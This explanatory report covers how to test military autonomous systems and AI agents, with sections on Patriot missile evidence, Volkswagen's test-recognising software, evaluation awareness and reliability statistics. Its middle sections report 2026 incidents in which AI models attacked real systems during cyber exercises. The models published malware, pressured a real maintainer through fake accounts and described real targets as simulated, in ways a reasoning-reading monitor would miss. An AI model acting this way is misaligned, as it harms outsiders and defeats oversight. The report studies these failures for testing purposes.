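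Raytheon and other critics replied that the frame rate of news video was too low. At 30 frames a second, two missiles approaching each other at 3 kilometres a second get 100 metres closer between frames, so the footage might not show a near miss or a hit as it happened. They added that news crews had filmed only some of the engagements. Lewis and Postol answered that many of the misses were much larger than the distance the missiles travelled between frames, and that the footage also showed explosions on the ground after supposed kills.

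A panel of physicists reviewed the dispute in *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (1999) and rejected the main criticisms of the video method. The footage is strong evidence against a success rate of 70 per cent or more, but it cannot establish the exact rate. Data from a few dozen working recorders might have settled most of the dispute in 1991.

### Anthropic's revised explanation

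On 30 July 2026, the AI developer Anthropic reported that its Claude models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations during cybersecurity exercises (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). In each exercise, a model had to find data hidden on a practice network. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left a connection open. Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures. It said Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation, as the models had regularly written in their reasoning.

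In September Anthropic withdrew that explanation. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company concedes that it should not have made strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". The new analysis compared the written reasoning with the logs and with replays, in which staff restarted a model from a chosen point in the log, often after changing something it had read.

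The most serious incident involved the model Claude Mythos 5. The log showed that it had published malicious software in a public software library, that 15 outside systems had installed it, and that the model had then entered a security company's live database. Throughout its reasoning, the model kept describing all this as a simulation. To test whether it could have recognised that the systems were real, Anthropic showed the results from its tools, one at a time, to fresh copies of the same model. The copies judged 79 per cent of the results to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly identified the evidence as real in only three places in its reasoning, or about 1 per cent of actions.

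Staff then used replays to test whether the model's supposed belief that it was in a simulation had caused the behaviour. Just before the model committed to its plan, they added technical evidence that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but the share in which it acted outside the practice network stayed at about 45 per cent. If the belief had been the cause, the actions should have become rarer as it weakened. The model avoided its original route in every replay only when told outright that the system was on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to carry out the same plan in 22 per cent of replays.

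Mythos 5's answers to questions were no more dependable. When asked mid-run whether it might be affecting real systems, it acknowledged the possibility 13 per cent of the time. This rose to 27 per cent when the question included an assurance that the operators would not read the answer.

In another incident, an unreleased research model recognised the name of a real company and stopped its attack. When Anthropic replayed the run from that point, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time. Anyone with only the original log could have wrongly concluded that this model stops once it realises that a target is real. In a third incident, the July explanation did not match even the model's written reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional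 target.

Anthropic also ran the logs through its automated monitors. One type, which reads a model's reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at risk. A similar monitor on an army's planning agent would have the same weakness.

It remains unclear whether Mythos 5 in any sense "knew" that its targets were real. Anthropic used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text, and the output suggested that the environment was real at 44 of the 234 actions where the model had called it simulated in its reasoning. But such tools can produce false descriptions, and the company treats the result as weak evidence. It also did not find a single cause in the model's training. There is better support for the conclusion that the model interpreted evidence in a biased way, because this rests on comparisons between replays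 that differed in one respect.

### What a model said about attacking and what it did

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident in the same month, though unlike Anthropic's partner it had allowed internet access on purpose. AISI's security team discovered the incident when it noticed unusual data transfers leaving the institute's research systems on 28 July, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*. Unlike the models' reasoning, the transfers were independent evidence. There were 19 cases of unsanctioned action in 122 attempts at two exercises, according to the technical report, which Willison quotes on his weblog. Mythos 5 was responsible for nine of these, in 43 runs (Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026)).

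In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The attempt failed, and AISI found no real-world harm (UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026)). The model referred to the people it targeted as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. In August, AISI said it was uncertain how far the model had recognised that these people were real.

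Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, using the summaries a model writes for itself when the full history of a long task no longer fits in its memory. They took a summary from just before the attack and inserted up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They then either let the model continue, with a simulator standing in for the internet, or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of its task.

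After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. But with all 16 additions, it still continued attacking in every replay. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 replays. A tester who had only interviewed the model would have passed it because its answers would have been correct.

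Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where, when asked, they answered that an attack would cause real harm. The size of this gap between answers and actions depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in three models.

Järviniemi and colleagues also examined the reasons models gave for calling the maintainer simulated. Mythos 5, for example, often inferred that the maintainer must be an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants. Human programmers who use such assistants keep the same kind of file, so it was not evidence either way. The researchers listed 15 types of clearly invalid argument, and all of them supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Random errors would have supported both conclusions. Mythos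 5 also made more of these errors than less capable models from the same developer, so lack of ability is a poor explanation. The researchers call the pattern "motivated reasoning" and suspect that it results from training that favours finishing the task, but they had no access to the training data that could confirm this.

The researchers also built 100 simulated exercises, because one log could not show whether the incident was a fluke. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent, while four other models did so in 8 per cent or fewer and two never did. These rates are hard to apply to real use, partly because some models suspected they were in a test.

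Anthropic and AISI got different results when they tested whether added evidence would stop Mythos 5. One plain sentence kept the model from its original route in Anthropic's replays, but 16 additions did not stop it in AISI's. The two investigations covered different incidents and also put the new information in different places. Anthropic put its sentence in the latest result the model had received, whereas AISI put its additions in a summary of earlier work. In another of Anthropic's experiments, a reminder of the task's limits stopped the model 90 per cent of the time if it came immediately before the next action, but only 40 per cent of the time if it came three turns earlier. Testers who want to know whether a planning agent respects a restriction should therefore check late in a long task as well as just after giving the order.

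### Errors in the records and their analysis

A complete log is useful only if someone finds the relevant part of it. Before its July report, Anthropic had an AI search about 141,000 transcripts, but the selection left out a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff discovered the omission in August while gathering material for an outside review by METR, and found a fourth incident, which had happened in January. The company then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, and Claude's review of those found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

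The methods of analysis need calibration, just as a radar does. Both investigations used language models to sort thousands of outputs into categories, such as whether a passage acknowledged possible harm. Anthropic warns that its staff could not check all of these judgements by hand, and has more confidence in differences between conditions than in any single percentage. A classifier that is too strict will lower the figures with and without added evidence by similar amounts, so the difference between them can still be about right even though both figures are too low. Testers can measure the classifier's error rate by having people label a random sample without seeing its labels.

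Replays also rely on simulated tool results, and a model may notice that they are simulated. AISI left GPT-6 Astra out of its replays of the incident because the model noticed too often for the results to be reliable. Järviniemi and colleagues also acknowledge that they relied heavily on self-reports, namely models' reasoning and answers. The log of what Mythos 5 did in July does not have these problems.

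Outsiders can check some of this work. Anthropic published the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident from its own exercises and signed an agreement that gives METR wide access to other transcripts and to staff. AISI let a few researchers from both organisations read its unredacted transcripts, and is sharing them with METR too. In the Patriot dispute, outside analysts had to work from television footage because much of the Army's evidence was secret or had never existed. A military programme can rarely publish its logs, but it can give the complete set, including runs it considers uninteresting, to security-cleared analysts who do not work for the contractor or the programme manager.

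## Does behaviour in a test carry over to the field?

An accurate record of a test shows what a system did during the test, but the official who has to field the system wants to know what it will do next year, in another country, against an enemy who has not agreed to any rules of engagement. The system may behave differently in the field because the test left something out, because it responded to signs that it was being tested, or because it has changed since.

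### What tests leave out

A simulator contains only what its programmers put in. A simulated drone may have no dust on its lens and no vibration to blur its pictures, and the netting over a simulated lorry may not flap in the wind. Testers can measure how much such omissions matter by running the same scenarios in simulation and on a range. Suppose the example drone looks for a lorry in 30 scenarios:

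| | Found on the range | Missed on the range | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found in simulation | 19 | 8 | 27 |
| Missed in simulation | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 21 | 9 | 30 |

The drone finds the lorry in 90 per cent of the simulated runs and 70 per cent of the live ones. Subtracting 20 points from every later simulation result would be a mistake, because the eight lorries that the drone found only in simulation may have something in common. If seven of them stood against a low sun, the simulator probably handles glare badly, and its results for overcast days may still be accurate.

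The move to a real aircraft can also expose faults that earlier reviews missed. The Department of Defense describes an uncrewed aircraft, controlled by a neural network, that had already gone through its mandatory airworthiness and safety reviews. Before the test flights, experts traced how commands passed between the people and the software, and looked for ways each command could cause harm. They found 50 more safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes in the flight test procedures. One issue was that the manoeuvre for handing control safely back to a human might not have been safe.

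A live range has real dust and glare, but developers become familiar with it. After two years of trials, the developer's training pictures may include the range's only farm road and its three lorries from every angle, so the detector's score there is weak evidence of how it will perform on other farm roads. Testers can check for this by moving one trial to a place the developer has never visited, but they cannot test countermeasures that nobody has thought of yet. Repaired versions of KataGo, a Go-playing program, stopped the ring attacks their developers knew about but still lost to new ones.

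Some of the clearest measurements of the difference between a test and ordinary use come from cars. For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), Thompson, Carder and colleagues put portable instruments in three diesel cars and drove them through Californian cities, along motorways and up a mountain. All three models were certified as meeting the American limit for nitrogen oxide emissions, and none of the cars' own diagnostic systems reported a fault. One car stayed within the limit on most routes but emitted about ten times the limit on the mountain road. A standard laboratory test, with the car on rollers, doesn't include a mountain, which may be enough to explain the result.

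### Volkswagen's test-recognising software

The other two cars exceeded the limit far more widely, although both had passed the standard test cycle in a Californian government laboratory.

| Emissions control | Laboratory result | On the road |
|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen oxide trap | 0.022 g/km, about half the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| Urea injection | 0.016 g/km, just over a third of the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |

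On the road, the first car emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much as in the laboratory, and the second roughly 14 to 54 times as much. The engines were already warm on the road, which should have lowered emissions, because cold starts normally produce more. On a journey of nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State, the second car averaged six times the limit. It fell below the limit on flat stretches at a steady 120 kilometres an hour, so it might have passed a road test conducted only on flat motorway.

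The regulators learned of the problem from the study, after their own routine checks had found nothing. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software that detected emissions tests and turned the emissions controls fully on only during a test. According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the cars emitted up to 40 times the limit in normal driving, and the company had sold about 590,000 affected vehicles from model years 2009 to 2016. Volkswagen agreed in January 2017 to plead guilty to three criminal counts.

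The portable instruments revealed the excess but not its cause. Thompson and colleagues had tested only three cars and limited their conclusions to them. Contag, Li and colleagues later analysed the software itself. In *How They Did It*, they argue that regulators had created the opportunity to cheat by using a standardised test and treating the car as a black box. Kirill Levchenko, one of these researchers, concluded that laboratory testing on rollers "is just not enough anymore" (UC San Diego).

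Regulators have since tried to make their tests harder to recognise. The ICCT (2019), the research organisation that had commissioned the road study, describes a procedure that adds thorough road testing and varies conditions that should have little effect on emissions, such as air temperature, test length and how the car is prepared. In two cars, small changes in temperature raised emissions sharply, and the effects of the suspected devices were cumulative.

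Military testers could copy this procedure. They might repeat a successful drone flight with the route reversed, the start an hour later and the lorries on a different road. If the drone then fails, its software depends on details of the original test. The cause could be fraud or training on too few places. Testers may not be able to tell which from the flights alone, but the drone is equally unreliable either way.

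Deliberate cheating wouldn't require artificial intelligence. A few lines of code could compare the drone's position with the coordinates of a known test range, or check whether someone had plugged in a telemetry recorder. A contractor whose payment depends on a test score would have much the same motive as Volkswagen. Testers can make this harder by keeping recording equipment on the drone in ordinary use as well as trials, and by measuring some field missions with instruments that the contractor doesn't know about.

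### Can language models recognise a test?

Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to recognise an emissions test, but a language model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, because its training data include many descriptions of them. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models the records of 413 test runs and 333 real uses and asked which were which. The score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real use, so guessing would give 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model tested in each of the three commercial families scored highest. All three families now have newer models, so the best current score may be higher.

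Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so they treat these scores as an upper limit on what a model would notice unasked. That assumes the models answered honestly, which nobody has checked. The real conversations also came from public collections, which may differ from what a given company's customers type.

Recognition affects the test's result only if the model also behaves differently when it suspects a test. Let q be the share of runs in which an agent suspects a test, and r the rate at which it oversteps its orders. If suspicion is the only thing that differs between the exercise and the field, then

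field rate − test rate = (q in tests − q in the field) × (r when unsuspecting − r when suspecting)

Suppose the convoy agent suspects a test in 80 per cent of exercises and 20 per cent of real tasks. It oversteps its orders 1 per cent of the time when it is suspicious and 10 per cent when it isn't. Testers will measure a rate of 2.8 per cent, but the rate in the field will be 8.2 per cent. The difference disappears if the agent suspects a test equally often in both settings, however much suspicion changes its behaviour. Testers therefore don't have to convince the agent that an exercise is real, as long as it is just as suspicious of real tasks.

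Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, simulated ordinary programming work that models struggled to distinguish from real use. They took tasks from UK AISI's own use of a coding assistant and recreated them with simulated users and copies of the real tools. When asked to pick the simulation from a pair of records, the best model was right 62 per cent of the time, and most did worse than guessing. But the models could still recognise the scenarios that mattered most, in which an agent had an opportunity to sabotage safety research. Without prompting, one model mentioned the possibility of a test in 12.7 per cent of cases and another in 26.5 per cent. When the models reasoned at length first, these figures rose to 17.1 and 36.3 per cent.

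Souly and colleagues point out that some of a model's suspicion that it is being tested comes from the task itself, because models seldom meet such high-stakes situations in ordinary use. Making the simulation more realistic won't remove that suspicion. An agent that has spent a year on fuel orders may find a real request to plan an attack just as suspicious as a simulated one. In that case the exercise is a fair test of how the agent will behave in the field, but the army risks deploying an agent that treats a war as an exercise. In the 2026 cybersecurity incidents, models attacked real targets while describing them as simulated.

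Testers can't rely on a model to mention its suspicions. For every model examined in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a simple classifier could tell tests from real use by the model's internal activity, scoring above 0.7 on the same scale. This shows that the model contains the information, but not that it acts on the information. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites some evidence that models do, from an experiment by Abdelnabi and Salem in which artificially changing a model's awareness of a test altered its safety-related behaviour. The size and direction of the effect varied between models.

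When a model suspects a test, the direction of the bias in the results may depend on what it suspects. A model that thinks its conduct is being judged has a reason to behave well, so the test makes it look safer than it is. If it thinks its targets are imaginary, it may be more reckless than it would be in reality. Järviniemi and colleagues found both problems in 100 simulated exercises. Anthropic's later models attacked outsiders much less often than Mythos 5 did, but they were also much more likely to suspect a test of their conduct, a suspicion Mythos 5 raised in only 2 per cent of runs. The improvement could come from better behaviour, better recognition of tests, or both. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89 per cent of runs that the results from its tools were fabricated, so its attack rate of 32 per cent is hard to apply to real networks.

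Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence, even if the model has written that the situation isn't real, because some models write the same thing during real use. Good behaviour needs closer inspection. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code in these exercises, but the main reasons it gave for stopping were practical obstacles, so it might go further on a network without them.

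Very little of this applies to the example drone. Its detector classifies images and has no concept of a test, although it can depend on features found at only one test range. The same is true of a flight-path planner trained by trial and error. The main concern is agents built on language models, such as those that summarise intelligence or propose convoy routes, and any vehicle that uses a language model to interpret its orders.

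Military exercises contain unusually obvious clues that the events are not real. Staff often label every message as part of an exercise, use invented country names and start the simulated war on a Monday. The labels keep people from mistaking a practice order for a real one, so removing them everywhere would be dangerous. Testers could instead disconnect the agent from real units and remove the labels from its copy of the messages, while leaving them on every screen that people see.

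### How a system changes after its test

A new version of the drone's detector is an obvious change, and the 2023 directive already requires testing after changes to a weapon. But software agents can change without an update. In the battlefield-picture example from Richard and colleagues, the agent stores its own conclusions as it works. After three months, its behaviour depends partly on conclusions that didn't exist when testers approved it. The model and software are still the same, so the configuration records show no change and nothing prompts a new test. Wiping the memory every night would restore the tested version, but the agent couldn't do its job without that memory.

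New tools and partners also change how an agent behaves. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker obtained unsafe results 43 per cent of the time by using two language models together, compared with less than 3 per cent when attacking either model alone. The attacker chose the combination to do harm, so the figure doesn't predict how a headquarters system would fail, but it is a good reason to retest the whole system when someone adds an agent.

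The US Department of Defense recommends testing a system after it enters service, partly because complete testing beforehand is often impossible and many serious failures are very rare. Its guidebook recommends continuous monitoring, regular trials in realistic scenarios and red teams that attack the fielded system. The department acknowledges that this takes staff and money, can disrupt operations and creates sensitive data. A unit that needs all six of its drones on patrol will not want to lend two of them to a red team, so a programme should buy spare drones for testing from the start.

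An army also has to decide what makes a new test necessary. It could agree on triggers like these before fielding:

| Trigger | What testers repeat |
|---|---|
| New version of the detector | Fixed image tests, a sample of flights and the red team's earlier attacks |
| New tool or additional agent | Whole missions with all the components connected |
| Unexplained change in behaviour | The same tasks with parts of the stored memory removed |
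| New enemy countermeasure | An adaptive trial that includes it |
| Expiry date of a claim | The tests that supported the claim |

Not every small change needs a full trial. Richard and colleagues suggest borrowing an approach from medical device regulation, where a manufacturer can agree in advance on a limited range of modifications. For the drone, this might cover retraining the detector on more pictures of the same kinds of vehicle, as long as it still passes the fixed tests. Adding a new kind of target would fall outside the agreement.

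Expiry dates are useful because people may miss the other triggers. They should differ between claims, since some evidence goes out of date faster. A measurement of how far the drone flies on a new battery might stay valid for two years, while a claim that it resists the enemy's jammers might need checking after two months. Richard and colleagues also want someone to be responsible for the remaining uncertainty. When a claim expires, that person should have to renew it, restrict the drone to missions that don't depend on it, or explain why they have done neither.

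### Comparing a fielded agent with a frozen copy

To detect unexplained changes, testers can keep a frozen copy of an agent, with the model, settings and starting memory that they approved. Richard and colleagues suggest periodically giving this copy a sample of the live inputs that the fielded agent received. The copy's answers go only to the testers, so it cannot affect operations.

For the convoy agent, testers might replay 200 route requests a week. They first run two identical frozen copies, which choose different roads in 16 cases, or 8 per cent, through random variation alone. In the first week of service, the fielded agent differs from the frozen copy in 17 cases. By the tenth week it differs in 48, or 24 per cent, three times as many as random variation produced at the start.

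The comparison shows that the agent has changed, but not whether it has become worse. The agent may have learned that a bridge collapsed in week three, information the frozen copy lacks unless the request includes it. Or it may still be following a commander's preference that lapsed a month ago. Reviewers have to examine the 48 cases, and they can remove stored items one at a time to find which one caused the difference.

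An automatic monitor that keeps updating its baseline for normal behaviour could miss this. If it compared each week only with the week before, it would register only small changes and raise no alarm. The frozen copy is a fixed reference, so slow changes add up until someone can see them.

This method can't detect every problem. Any fault that the agent had on its first day is also in the copy, so the two can agree and both be wrong. The comparison also can't reveal a change in the enemy's behaviour. If raiders learn to ambush the roads that the agent prefers, both versions will keep recommending those roads and the comparison will show nothing unusual, so testers also need to know what happened to the convoys. As in any replay, the copy receives only the reports that the fielded agent chose to read, so the comparison doesn't show whether the copy would have looked for others.

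### Ukraine's combat data

In combat, drones face real physics, unfamiliar ground and an enemy who can invent new methods. Ukraine has turned combat into something close to a continuous drone trial. Its Ministry of Defence counted 819,737 video-confirmed drone strikes in 2025, including nearly 240,000 on enemy personnel, 62,000 on light vehicles, 29,000 on heavy vehicles and 32,000 on other drones. A central system covering all of the country's defence forces records each strike (Euromaidan Press' *Drones now account for over 80% of all strikes on enemy targets*).

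Ukrainian units earn points for confirmed strikes and exchange them for drones, ground robots and electronic warfare equipment in an online market called Brave1 (Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, *The Defence Forces of Ukraine have hit more than 800,000 enemy targets*, 2026). They ordered more than 181,000 items this way in 2026, and around 95 per cent of drone units had joined the scheme (*More than 181,000 drones, UGVs, EW systems and other equipment delivered*, 2026). The ministry also uses the points to identify effective technologies and expand their use quickly (Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, *Defence Forces of Ukraine have struck more than 1 million enemy targets*). A drone that stops working against a new Russian jammer should therefore lose orders without anyone writing a test report, and few peacetime programmes could react as fast.

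Mykhailo Fedorov, the defence minister, described the results as "real, verified battlefield data" (Resilience Media (2026)). Requiring video is much better than accepting a crew's word, but the published totals count successes, and a tester also needs to know how many attempts failed. Suppose crews launch 1,000 drones of model A and get 300 confirmed hits, and launch 400 of model B and get 200. Model A has more hits, but its hit rate is 30%, compared with 50% for model B. Buying by total hits would favour the drones already in widest use.

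Trends in the total are ambiguous for the same reason. The ministry recorded about 2,250 strikes a day in 2025. In 2026 it had recorded more than 800,000 by mid-June, or about 4,800 a day. The increase could come from better drones, more drones, or more units sending in their videos.

The footage is also selective. Checking a video can expose a false claim, but it can't reveal failures that nobody submitted. Jamming makes this worse because it can cut off the video as it defeats the drone. If the attacking drone carries the only camera, the recording ends at impact and the damage has to be judged without footage. A second drone filming from a distance would provide a more independent record.

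Units, manufacturers and the ministry all benefit from a high count. UNN, a Ukrainian news agency, reports that the president and the minister honoured the units with the most points and the manufacturers whose drones had killed the most Russians. The ministry that publishes the figures also runs the programme. These incentives give units a reason to choose targets that are easy to film and worth many points. Even if the figures are accurate, a drone used against easy targets will look better than one used against hard ones.

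The data are even less informative about autonomy. The ministry divides its total by type of target, but a tester would need to know which drones had a pilot throughout and which steered themselves for the last few hundred metres. The most serious failure of an autonomous weapon might be to attack a civilian car, and no unit would submit a video of that for points. The points system rewards confirmed strikes on the enemy, so it can't measure how often drones strike anyone else.

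A failed trial on a range wastes an afternoon, but a failure in combat can kill bystanders or the soldiers relying on the drone. For a country under invasion, waiting also leads to deaths, because a drone can't protect anyone while it is still in the laboratory. The danger of waiting is a strong argument for using combat to choose between drones that have already passed basic safety tests. It is a much weaker argument for using combat to find out whether a drone can distinguish a soldier from a farmer, because testers can study that first with recorded pictures and unarmed flights.

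Some inexpensive additions would make the combat data far more informative. Crews could log every launch before take-off, so that analysts know how many attempts failed. When a new version of the software arrives, the army could install it on a random half of the drones in each crate, and crews could take the next drone in line for each mission. Both versions would then encounter similar weather, targets and jamming, so a difference in their hit rates would probably come from the software. Observers could also film a random sample of missions from a second drone, whatever the outcome.

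Even then, the results would apply only to that front in those months. A drone that succeeds over Ukrainian fields may fail over a humid coast or among different radio signals, and another enemy may already have studied the same footage. Foreign armies that buy the drone on its combat record would still have to test it against the opponents they expect to face.

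## How much confidence can the results justify?

Suppose a search program has found a way to make the example patrol boat lose its target, and the boat has also completed 300 trials without a failure. Neither result alone justifies a decision, but an official might reject the boat after seeing only the failure or field it after seeing only the clean trials.

In simulation, the boat lost the motorboat when a decoy appeared straight ahead at 210 seconds. This proves that the boat can fail, even if it succeeds in other scenarios. Richard and colleagues repeat an old rule of software testing, that tests can show the presence of faults but not their absence. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) likewise describe some red teaming as an "existence proof", which provides examples of bad behaviour without measuring how common it is.

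The search found one failure in nine runs, but 11 per cent is not the boat's failure rate, because the program chose scenarios in order to find failures. Testers can learn more by repeating the scenario in which the boat failed with different waves and sensor noise. If the boat loses track of the motorboat in 14 of 20 repeats, the decoy works about 70 per cent of the time when an enemy releases it at that moment. Testers can't use the simulator to estimate how often an enemy will do so.

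### Trials without a failure

Suppose the example drone fails with probability p on each flight, and the flights are independent, so the result of one gives no information about the next. The chance of n flights without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers look for the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent, and treat it as the highest failure rate that the clean flights leave plausible:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

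The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, 2.996, rounded up. Testers need 299 clean flights to support a claim of 99 per cent reliability, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05 and 0.99²⁹⁸ is just over it.

| Reliability claimed | Clean flights needed | Time at three flights a day |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 10 days |
| 99% | 299 | 100 days |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 2.7 years |
| 99.9999999% | About 3 billion | 2.7 million years |

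The figure of 2,995 also appears in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), and the 3 billion in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026). Both papers concern software that takes little compute to run, but the same arithmetic applies to drones.

People often confuse the two percentages in such a claim. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for testing learned controllers, distinguishes them explicitly. The 99 per cent is the reliability that the army requires of the drone. The 95 per cent means that a drone below that standard would pass the test at most 5 per cent of the time. If a hundred designs each failed on average once in a hundred flights, about five of them would still complete 299 flights without a failure. If a programme gave one such design ten attempts at the test, it would have about a 40 per cent chance of getting at least one clean result,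 which it could then report without mentioning the others. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* avoids this problem with a bound that stays valid however often testers look at the results, but it requires somewhat more trials.

A test can continue after a failure. With one failure, testers need 473 flights to support the same 99 per cent claim, and with two they need 628. But if the developer repairs the fault, the drone becomes a new system and the flight count starts again.

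The number of extra trials needed after a failure can also depend on how the failure is recorded. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied a monitor that either lets a self-driving car continue or intervenes. It can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. They calculated how many more correct decisions a very sceptical assessor would want after one failure in about 900 billion decisions. An analysis that distinguished the two types of failure required about 10 trillion, roughly a thousand times as many as one that only counted failures. Under weaker assumptions about what the assessor knew beforehand, no number was enough. A log that doesn't record the type of failure can therefore make the evidence look stronger than it is, even if analysts use it cautiously.

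How much a clean record shows also depends on how well testers can detect failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm before trusting a finding of no harm. The hypothetical armed drone reported a hit after 40 per cent of its misses, so its reports revealed only 60 per cent of them. If it reported hits in all of 300 attacks, testers could put the upper limit on its miss rate at 3 / (300 × 0.6), or 1.7 per cent. Independent hit scoring would lower the limit to 1 per cent if it confirmed all 300 hits.

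### Flights on the same day

Three flights on one afternoon share the same light, wind, crew and perhaps the same farm. If the drone copes with one of them, it will probably cope with the others, so the second and third flights add less information than the first. Statisticians express this as a correlation, ρ, which is 0 if the flights in a group are unrelated and 1 if they always have the same result. For n trials in groups of m, a common approximation is

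effective number of trials = n / [ 1 + (m − 1)ρ ]

Suppose testers make 300 flights in 30 groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.5 within each group. The flights are then equivalent to 300 / 5.5, or about 55, independent flights. With no failures, 300 independent flights would support a reliability of 99 per cent, but the grouped flights support only about 95 per cent.

Extra flights on the same day soon add almost no information. At a correlation of 0.5, three flights provide as much information as 1.5 independent ones, ten provide as much as 1.8, and the equivalent never reaches 2 however many are flown. A tester with a fixed budget should therefore prefer more days and more places to more flights per day. Images have the same problem in a more extreme form. Ten seconds of video at 30 frames a second contains 300 pictures of a lorry, but a detector that recognises the lorry in one frame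 will usually recognise it in the next. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* similarly warns against counting several invoices from one supplier's template as independent.

*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) gives other reasons why failures cluster. A vehicle can drive into conditions it handles badly and stay in them for some time, and one error can corrupt the software's internal state and cause more errors. Salako and Zhao also found that, in some cases, a perfect record justifies less confidence than a record with a few failures. Salako and Muhammad explain that an unreliable system can have a long run of successes if conditions remain easy. As the run gets longer, an assessor who doubts that the trials were independent may therefore find easy conditions a better explanation than reliability.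 A few scattered failures would at least show that the trials had included some difficult conditions.

If every flight succeeds, testers can't estimate the correlation between flights on the same day from passes and failures, because the results don't vary. They can instead use earlier developmental tests that included failures, or a continuous measure such as the drone's distance from the lorry. If the distance varies much more from day to day than within a day, the flights on each day are strongly correlated.

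### Variation between identical runs

Software agents can behave differently when the same test is repeated, especially in long tasks, where a small early difference may lead to a different plan. Testers therefore need to report how the results vary as well as their average.

Suppose the example convoy agent is run 15 times in each of 20 scenarios and chooses a safe road in 270 of the 300 runs, a success rate of 90 per cent. It might have failed once or twice in every scenario, or it might have failed every time in two scenarios and succeeded every time in the other 18. An officer could reduce the scattered failures by running the agent three times and taking the majority answer, but this would not help in the two scenarios where it always fails. Richard and colleagues similarly warn that an overall success rate can hide severe instability in particular tasks.

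Random variation can also look like progress. If the old version of the agent succeeds in 41 of 50 independent runs and the new one in 45, the measured improvement is 8 percentage points, with an uncertainty of about 14 points either way. Richard and colleagues cite an analysis of ten recent designs for coordinating several agents. For seven of them, the reported effects were smaller than the variation between runs. Testers should measure this variation first, as they did with the two frozen copies of the convoy agent.

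### From a directed search to a failure rate

Importance sampling lets testers concentrate on dangerous scenarios and still estimate how often a system will fail in ordinary use. A program draws scenarios at random but makes the dangerous ones more common than they are in reality. It then gives each failure a weight that corrects for this:

estimated failure rate = (1/n) × sum of [ p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ) ] × cᵢ

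Here xᵢ is the scenario in run i, p(xᵢ) is its probability in real use, q(xᵢ) is its probability in the test, and cᵢ is 1 if the system failed and 0 if it didn't.

Suppose the patrol boat meets rough seas on 1 per cent of its missions, but testers use them in half of 1,000 simulated runs. The boat fails in 100 of the 500 rough runs and none of the 500 calm ones. Each failure has a weight of 0.01 / 0.5, or 0.02, so the estimated failure rate is 100 × 0.02 / 1,000, or 0.2 per cent. In 1,000 runs that matched real conditions, the boat would have met rough seas about ten times and failed about twice, too few for a good estimate.

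Testers should interpret the calm runs carefully because a single failure among them, with a weight of 1.98, would have doubled the estimate. Even with no failures, 500 calm runs are consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.6 per cent in calm water, three times the overall estimate. Testers should therefore report the uncertainty as well as the estimate.

The patrol boat's original nine-run search can't provide such an estimate, because it chose each scenario by rule and so had no known probabilities q. To get one, testers can use a search to find dangerous regions and then draw a new random sample that favours them. This takes many more runs than finding one failure because, as Uesato and colleagues point out, an estimate has to cover every kind of failure. In the humanoid simulation, where finding a fall typically took 33 attempts, they needed 15,000 to estimate the rate of falls to within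 a factor of three, with 95 per cent confidence. Ordinary random testing needed 510,000. For the simulated car, the numbers were 750 and 11,000.

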